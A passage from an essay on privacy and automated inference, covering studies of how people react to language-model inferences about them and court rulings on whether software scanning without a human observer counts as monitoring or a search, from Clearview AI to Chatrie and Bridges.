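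Lermen and colleagues think models mostly use the clues that a skilled investigator would notice, but make the work much cheaper. This matters whatever the exact rates, because cost helps determine whether someone is identifiable under European law. Old forum posts that were anonymous in practice may therefore become personal data, even if their text stays the same.

### How people react to inferences about themselves

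People who looked themselves up with Staufer and Morehouse's tool considered only 4% of the answers a violation of their privacy, and only 5% of the correct ones. This may be partly because few of them chose to check anything as sensitive as a medical condition. Still, 72% said they would want language models to erase or correct personal data the models generate about them.

Inferences from a person's own conversations can be more personal. In a study by Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, 18 regular ChatGPT users uploaded their chat histories to a tool that used a language model to make inferences about them. Each participant picked six inferences to rate, and the tool added others it had scored as especially sensitive, for a total of 215.

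Participants rated 77% of the inferences as accurate, and their average comfort was 4 out of 5. But 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference. They were least comfortable with inferences that were both intrusive and surprising, which averaged 1.7. When one woman read that she might be socially isolated, she said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She had not expected that anyone could work that out from her earlier chats.

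Inaccurate inferences made participants uncomfortable more often than accurate ones did. Participants were uncomfortable with 15 of the 166 inferences they considered accurate and 22 of the about 34 they considered inaccurate. In one case, the tool treated a detail from a job advertisement that a participant had pasted into a chat as a fact about the participant. In another, it inferred a habit from a single request. These participants cared about false inferences as well as true ones, although philosophers who hold that only true beliefs can reduce privacy may be right about what the word "privacy" means.

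Some of the accurate but unwelcome inferences concerned gender identity or unpublished research. Participants tended to want wrong inferences corrected. They sometimes accepted that an accurate inference existed but wanted limits on who could use it.

The sample was small and unusually familiar with AI. The researchers also built the tool to produce such inferences, so the study doesn't show that ChatGPT draws the same conclusions during an ordinary chat. It is better evidence of whom people trust with these conclusions. Average comfort was 3.75 out of 5 when the chatbot's provider used an inference to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it, and 2.34 when other companies' software used it to act for the user. One participant had decided that help with writing emails was worth the intrusion by the provider, but that decision didn't extend to advertisers.

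## Does it matter whether a human ever looks?

The ChatGPT users who rated inferences about themselves could object to those inferences because a tool had displayed them. Software also scans, sorts and compares people's data without showing anybody the results, and Posner thought this could not invade anyone's privacy. Since he wrote, judges in several countries have ruled on software that scanned faces, emails, phone locations and number plates. They reached different conclusions, partly because the laws they applied set different tests.

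### Clearview and the unwatched camera

Clearview AI, an American company that sells face searches to clients in law enforcement and national security, is a real counterpart to the invented company that filed away a stranger's face. The Upper Tribunal's decision in *ICO v Clearview AI Inc* (2025) describes how its system works. Programs called crawlers copy pictures from public web pages. Other software discards pictures without a face and computes a vector for each face in the rest. Clearview stores the vectors of similar faces close together to make searching more efficient. It also keeps each picture, along with its web address, any caption, and the name and description of the social media profile it came from. By October 2022, Clearview had over 20 billion pictures and was adding about 75 million a day.

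A client who uploads a photograph of a person gets back up to 120 pictures, with a green circle for a very close likeness and an amber one for a weaker likeness. The client, not the software, decides whether a picture shows the same person, and can then open the page it came from.

In May 2022 the UK's Information Commissioner, the national privacy regulator, fined Clearview £7.5 million for collecting pictures of UK residents. Clearview had no office in Britain, so British data protection law covered it only if its processing was related to monitoring the behavior of people there. Much of the case therefore depended on whether a company can monitor people without any person watching them.

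In 2023, the first tribunal to hear the case decided that Clearview's clients monitored people but Clearview did not. It reasoned that behavior is something a person does, so a description of it needs a verb, and a face vector describes no action. It called computing and sorting the vectors "an automated, mathematical exercise" that revealed nothing about anyone's behavior. The tribunal also found, on separate grounds concerning Clearview's foreign clients, that the Commissioner had no power to fine the company, and the Commissioner appealed.

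On appeal, Clearview's lawyer, Anya Proops, in effect defended a legal version of the view that nothing is revealed until a human looks. She argued that monitoring means looking, watching, scrutinizing or learning, and that nobody at Clearview could "see" the data. In her view, gathering and sorting data did not count as monitoring unless somebody then analyzed or used it.

The Commissioner's lawyer answered with the example of a hotel whose lobby camera records everyone who comes and goes. The Upper Tribunal agreed that the hotel is monitoring these people's behavior even if nobody ever plays the recording, because the hotel made the recording for somebody to consult if the need arose.

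Macnish could accept this and still say that the guests, like the owner of the unread diary, have lost no privacy. But the woman in the coffee shop picked up the diary to keep it safe, while the hotel records its guests so that it can look at them, and the tribunal's test depends on that purpose.

The judges thought words such as "watching" were likely to mislead because they describe what humans do, whereas legislators wrote this law for an age when machines collect data on a mass scale. They concluded that monitoring includes automatically collecting, sorting and storing data so that someone might later use it to profile people. No human needs to be involved, and the data needs no analysis beyond automated sorting.

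Clearview had also objected that it sorted its pictures by face, not by behavior. The judges thought this helped the Commissioner's case, because anyone who wants to track what people do will file the material under each person, as Clearview did.

They gave the example of one man whose pictures were in evidence. The pictures suggested that he had a child and a partner, and showed him smoking, drinking, performing music and carrying a handgun. Police had photographed him after arrest more than once. All of this was searchable before any client had uploaded his photograph.

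That example also shows a limit of the ruling. The judges relied on the pictures and captions, and criticized the first tribunal for considering only the vectors. They accepted that merely gathering data about behavior is unlikely to count as monitoring. The ruling would be harder to apply to a company that kept only a face vector, with no picture or web address.

The chatbot's activations for the retired teacher's message would be even harder to fit under the tribunal's definition of monitoring. The provider computes them to answer her question and may keep them for a while to avoid recomputing them, not to build a profile of her. OpenAI's age predictor comes closer to the definition, because OpenAI runs it to learn something about its users. The definition matters mainly for companies based abroad. A provider with an office in Britain would gain little by disputing whether it monitors people,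 because the law already covers what that office does.

The ruling settled only whether the Commissioner had jurisdiction. The judges sent the case back to the first tribunal, which has yet to decide whether Clearview broke the law and should pay the fine. According to an update to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), Clearview received permission on December 19, 2025 to appeal the jurisdiction question to the Court of Appeal. A review published in March by the law firm Ashfords, *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026), lists no later step, and the Court of Appeal doesn't appear to have ruled since.

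### When software recognizes a file that nobody has opened

American courts have had to decide almost the reverse question in several criminal cases, where prosecutors argued that a software scan was equivalent to a person looking and defendants disagreed.

The cases concern hashes, which are short strings of characters that a program computes from files. The same file always produces the same hash, and a different file is very unlikely to produce it. Nobody can recover a picture from its hash, whereas attackers can recover text from a model's activations.

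Google uses hashes to find images of child sexual abuse. An employee or contractor trained to recognize such images looks at one, and Google then computes its hash and adds it to a list, apparently without keeping the image. Software compares the hashes of files uploaded later with those on the list. When it finds a match, Google must report it to a national clearinghouse, which forwards the report to the police. Often nobody at Google or the clearinghouse opens the file before the report reaches the police.

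In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched four files attached to Luke Wilson's emails. Google's report gave each a two-character code for the general kind of image. An officer in San Diego opened all four without a warrant, then used detailed descriptions of them to get a warrant for the email account. A second warrant, for Wilson's home, led to a drive containing thousands of illegal images.

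The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not by companies, so Google was free to scan Wilson's email. The police could repeat any search Google had already made without a warrant, but they needed one to go further. The court had to decide whether opening the files went further than matching their hashes.

Two Supreme Court cases from the 1980s reached different results. In one, FedEx employees opened a damaged package, found bags of white powder and put them back. A federal agent could take the bags out again without a warrant because he learned only what the employees already had. In the other, a company mistakenly received boxes of film with explicit descriptions on the outside. Its staff held a film up to the light but couldn't make it out. FBI agents needed a warrant to run the films through a projector because that went beyond what the staff had done.

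Prosecutors argued that Google's scan was equivalent to viewing Wilson's images in full. The Ninth Circuit compared the match to the label on a film box, but thought it was less informative. Until the officer opened the files, nobody involved in the case knew what they showed or was certain that they were illegal. The judges threw out the evidence and the conviction.

The Second Circuit followed the same reasoning in *United States v. Maher* (2024), which involved a single file that Ryan Maher emailed to himself. The match showed only that two hashes were the same, so an officer who looked at the image learned more than Google had. The court still upheld Maher's conviction because the police had reasonably believed at the time that they needed no warrant. It added that the match might well have been enough to get a warrant.

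Other appeals courts have let the police open such files, including the Fifth Circuit in *United States v. Reddick* (2018), the Sixth Circuit in *United States v. Miller* (2020), and a California state court that ruled on the same four images of Wilson's. They reasoned that a match makes it practically certain what the officer will find, so opening the file only confirms it. The Sixth Circuit put the chance that two different files share a hash at about one in nine quintillion.

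That figure is less decisive than it looks because it covers accidental matches but not the possibility that the Google employee misjudged the original image. Google has also said its software can find "very similar" images as well as exact copies, and the figure may not apply to the similar ones. In Maher's case, the government offered no evidence of how reliable the software was.

Some disagreement would remain even if every match were correct, because the knowledge was divided between a Google employee and the software. The employee had once known what an image showed, but not that Wilson had a copy. The software linked a matching file to Wilson without keeping any record of what the file showed. Sattlecker, who treats an organization and its software as one agent, might say that Google had combined the two pieces of knowledge. The Ninth and Second Circuits looked for a person who had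 seen that particular file and found that no one had before the police did.

These two rulings are fairly close to Posner's view that a computer's scan can't take away anybody's privacy. If that is right, Wilson still had all of his when the officer opened the files, so the argument that excuses the scan also supports protecting him from the officer's search. Neither court decided whether the scan itself was harmless, and neither needed to, because a private company had carried it out.

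A separate rule might excuse even a scan by the government. In the FedEx case, the agent went further than the employees had by testing the powder with a chemical. The Supreme Court held that the test was not a search, because it could show only whether the powder was cocaine, and nobody has a legitimate interest in hiding cocaine. Prosecutors could make the same argument about a program that detects only illegal images, but in Wilson's case they chose not to. The argument depends on how little the test can reveal, so it would apply equally whether a person or a program ran it. It would not cover software that looked for something lawful, such as a user's age or a visit to a clinic.

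### Nineteen phones near a bank

In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. The police had no suspect, but a camera had recorded him apparently talking on a cell phone. They obtained a geofence warrant requiring Google to identify phones that had been within 150 meters of the building around that time.

Google held such records for people who had turned on Location History, which logged a phone's position about every two minutes. It stored the records of more than 500 million users in one repository. Google first gave the police data without names for 19 users who had been in the area during the hour around the robbery. The police chose nine of them and got records of their movements over a longer period, including outside the area. They then asked for the names of three users, one of whom was Okello Chatrie.

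On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Chatrie v. United States* that police conducted a search when they obtained Chatrie's phone location records from Google, because people reasonably expect such records to be private. The Court rejected the government's arguments that two hours of location data were too little to count as a search and that Chatrie had shared the data with Google voluntarily.

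That left open how far the search extended, a question Orin Kerr had hoped the case might answer. Chatrie's lawyers compared the first step, in which Google searched several hundred million people's records to find 19, to the general warrants that the Fourth Amendment prohibits. The majority did not decide the question and sent the case back to the court of appeals to consider whether each step of the warrant was lawful.

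Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, came closest to an answer. He regarded the location records as Chatrie's property, like a diary in Google's care. He wrote that the government searched them once when it made Google "rummage through" them at the first step, and again when it examined the results itself. The same logic seems to cover every other user whose records Google had to check, though he discussed only Chatrie's.

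Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought the police had never entered the records. Google used them to make a spreadsheet of where some people had been and gave it to the police. Alito compared this to asking a proofreader whether the author of a private memoir had been at the credit union during the robbery. But a proofreader has read the memoir and can refuse to discuss it, while Google's software extracted the data because a warrant required Google to run it.

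The majority combines two ideas. It dates the search from the moment the police got the data, which suggests that what the government learns is decisive. But it justifies protecting even two hours of data by pointing to everything the police *could* have requested. An official who can pick any two hours from a complete record of someone's movements has what the U.S. Supreme Court called "a virtual panopticon". The judges in the Clearview case would have recognized that concern, although they attached the legal consequences to an earlier stage.

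Google had already moved Location History from its own servers to users' devices in July 2025, and it told the court that it can no longer answer geofence warrants. Alito thought this made the case a poor one to decide. But NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) notes that many other apps, such as Starbucks's, still collect locations. It suggests that the ruling may also affect warrants for the names of everyone who typed a certain phrase into a search engine. It predicts that Chatrie himself will gain nothing, because the police relied on their warrant in good faith.

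### Number plates that a computer checks and deletes

In the Clearview and Chatrie cases, a company kept the data, so somebody could have looked at it later. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has ruled on a system that keeps no data for anyone to look at.

Police cameras beside a road photograph passing cars. Software reads each number plate, compares it with lists of wanted vehicles and deletes it if there is no match. In March 2008, in a case about police laws in Hesse and Schleswig-Holstein, the court held that such a scan does not interfere with the rights of drivers whose plates don't match, provided the system deletes the data immediately, without a trace, and before anybody can connect the plate to a person.

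The court changed its mind in December 2018, in a case brought by a man who regularly drove between Bavaria and Austria. He had challenged the Bavarian system, which checked about eight million plates a month and reported 40,000 to 50,000 matches. Nearly all were wrong, often because the software had misread a plate. An officer compared each photograph with the listed plate and deleted the mistakes, which left 500 to 600 real matches.

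A lower court had held in 2014 that a driver suffered no interference even if an officer examined the plate number and then deleted it, provided that the officer did not find out who owned the car. On that approach, neither the software's scan nor a brief human look counted as interference.

The Constitutional Court now held that the system interferes with the rights of every driver it checks, including those whose plates the software deletes within moments. It reasoned that the police have to check everybody to find the few they want, so they scan the other drivers deliberately and have an interest in each car that passes. The court thought people in a free society should generally be able to travel without the state recording them at will or making them account for their honesty. It allowed some of Bavaria's checks to continue, but the state has to justify them for all eight million plates.

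Orin Kerr's test would give a different answer, since a driver who doesn't match exposes almost nothing to any human. The German judges were instead protecting the freedom to go about without submitting to a check, which a driver can lose even if nobody learns where they went.

The judgment also differs from the Clearview ruling. The hotel's recording matters because somebody might play it one day. Nobody can consult a number plate that the software has deleted, so the interference must lie in the comparison itself. The software read the plate, treated it as information about that car and would have alerted an officer if the plate had been on the list. On the functional view, this counts as using the information, though the system has even less information about drivers than the bank's fraud software has about the bank's customers.

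### Live face recognition in Cardiff

English judges reached a similar conclusion about faces. South Wales Police mounted cameras on vans and poles to scan crowds at sports matches and concerts and on shopping streets. The software computed a vector for each face it detected and compared it with a watchlist of several hundred people. It deleted the vector almost immediately unless someone on the list was similar enough, in which case an officer compared the two pictures and decided whether to stop the person. By one estimate used in the case, the police scanned about 500,000 faces in 2017 and 2018.

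Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, believed police facial recognition cameras had scanned him while he was shopping in December 2017 and again at a protest a few months later. He was not on a watchlist, so if he was right, no officer had seen a match and the software had discarded his vector. In September 2019 the High Court still held that the police had interfered with his right to respect for private life. Taking and processing someone's facial biometrics was enough to interfere with that right, however briefly the software kept them.

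The High Court also held that the vectors of people who weren't on the list were personal data. The police didn't know Bridges's name, but the software had to distinguish his face from everyone else's to establish that he was not one of the people they wanted. Distinguishing him in this way counted as identifying him, even though the software found no match. The European Data Protection Board later adopted the same meaning of identification in its draft guidelines on anonymization.

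Bridges lost in the High Court because the judges thought the interference was lawful, but he won on appeal in August 2020. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, the Court of Appeal held that the rules left officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The police had also not done enough to find out whether the software was less accurate for women or for some ethnic groups.

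The police had pointed out that an officer always checked a match before anyone was stopped. The Court of Appeal did not think this excused them from investigating bias, partly because people also make mistakes in recognizing faces. Still, the officer's check was a safeguard in that part of the case, and a system that stopped people without one would have been worse for them. This is a problem for the view that privacy is safest when only machines are involved.

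But the judges did count the absence of an observer in the police's favor when they considered how serious the interference was. They thought the effect on Bridges was negligible, and refused to multiply it by the number of other people the cameras had scanned. The German court, by contrast, treated the large number of innocent drivers checked as part of what made the checks serious. If courts treat scanning half a million people as no more serious than scanning one, and consider each complaint separately, they may never take most of the system's effects into account.

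### Bulk interception, stage by stage

In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (May 2021), the European Court of Human Rights gave some weight to whether a human looked at the data, without making everything depend on it. The case concerned the kind of program that Snowden had revealed, in which GCHQ tapped the cables that carry internet traffic and searched what it collected.

The judges divided the process into stages. An agency first intercepts a large volume of messages, along with data about who sent them and when, and discards some of this material. Software then searches the rest using selectors, or search terms such as an email address. Analysts read some of the messages the software picks out. Finally, the agency keeps what it has found, writes reports and may share them with other governments.

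The court held that the right to respect for private life applies at every stage, and that the interference grows as the process continues. Intercepting messages and immediately discarding them is not especially serious. Storing them is already an interference, even if nobody uses them. The need for safeguards is greatest at the end, when an analyst examines what a particular person wrote.

This is roughly a compromise between Posner and his critics. Posner was right that much changes when an officer starts to read, but wrong that nothing has happened before then. It also fits Müller's argument that the scan and the human check are parts of one operation. The court therefore required "end-to-end" safeguards. It found that Britain's fell short because a government minister, not an independent body, approved the warrants, and because nobody outside the agency had to approve even the general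 kinds of selector. An analyst could also use a selector tied to an identifiable person without prior internal approval.

The court also held that storing information about someone's private life is an interference even if the information is coded and only a few people with the right computers can interpret it. It had said the same in 2008 about DNA profiles, which are lists of numbers that mean nothing to a casual reader. A face vector fits that description well, but a language model's weights fit it less well, because the court's rule starts from information that everyone agrees is there, and people dispute whether the weights contain any information about the politician.

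### When the law requires an observer

Fourth Amendment law depends mostly on what officials have seen or obtained. In the hash cases, the outcome depended on whether a person had already viewed the file. Chatrie requires a little less, since the police conducted a search by acquiring the location data. An officer who received the spreadsheet and never opened it would presumably still have conducted a search.

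Data protection law seldom requires that a person has looked at the data. Clearview counted as monitoring people because it had organized their pictures for clients to use. The European Data Protection Board's test for AI models concerns how likely it is that someone could extract personal data, not whether anyone has. A company can change the outcome by making the data harder to use, as Google did when it moved location records onto people's phones.

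In the rulings on number plates and live face recognition, the judges objected to the state checking people against a list. The possibility of later use cannot explain these rulings, because the software had already deleted the data. Whether a human looked affected how serious the interference was and what safeguards it needed, but not whether it had occurred.

These differences would matter if the police had a chatbot provider list every user over 70 who seemed to live alone, and the software wrongly left the retired teacher off. No officer would learn anything about her beyond her absence from the list, and she would never know the software had assessed her. Under the German court's reasoning, the police would still have to justify checking her, just as they would for the people on the list. In the United States, her position would depend on the question the Supreme Court left open in Chatrie's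 case.
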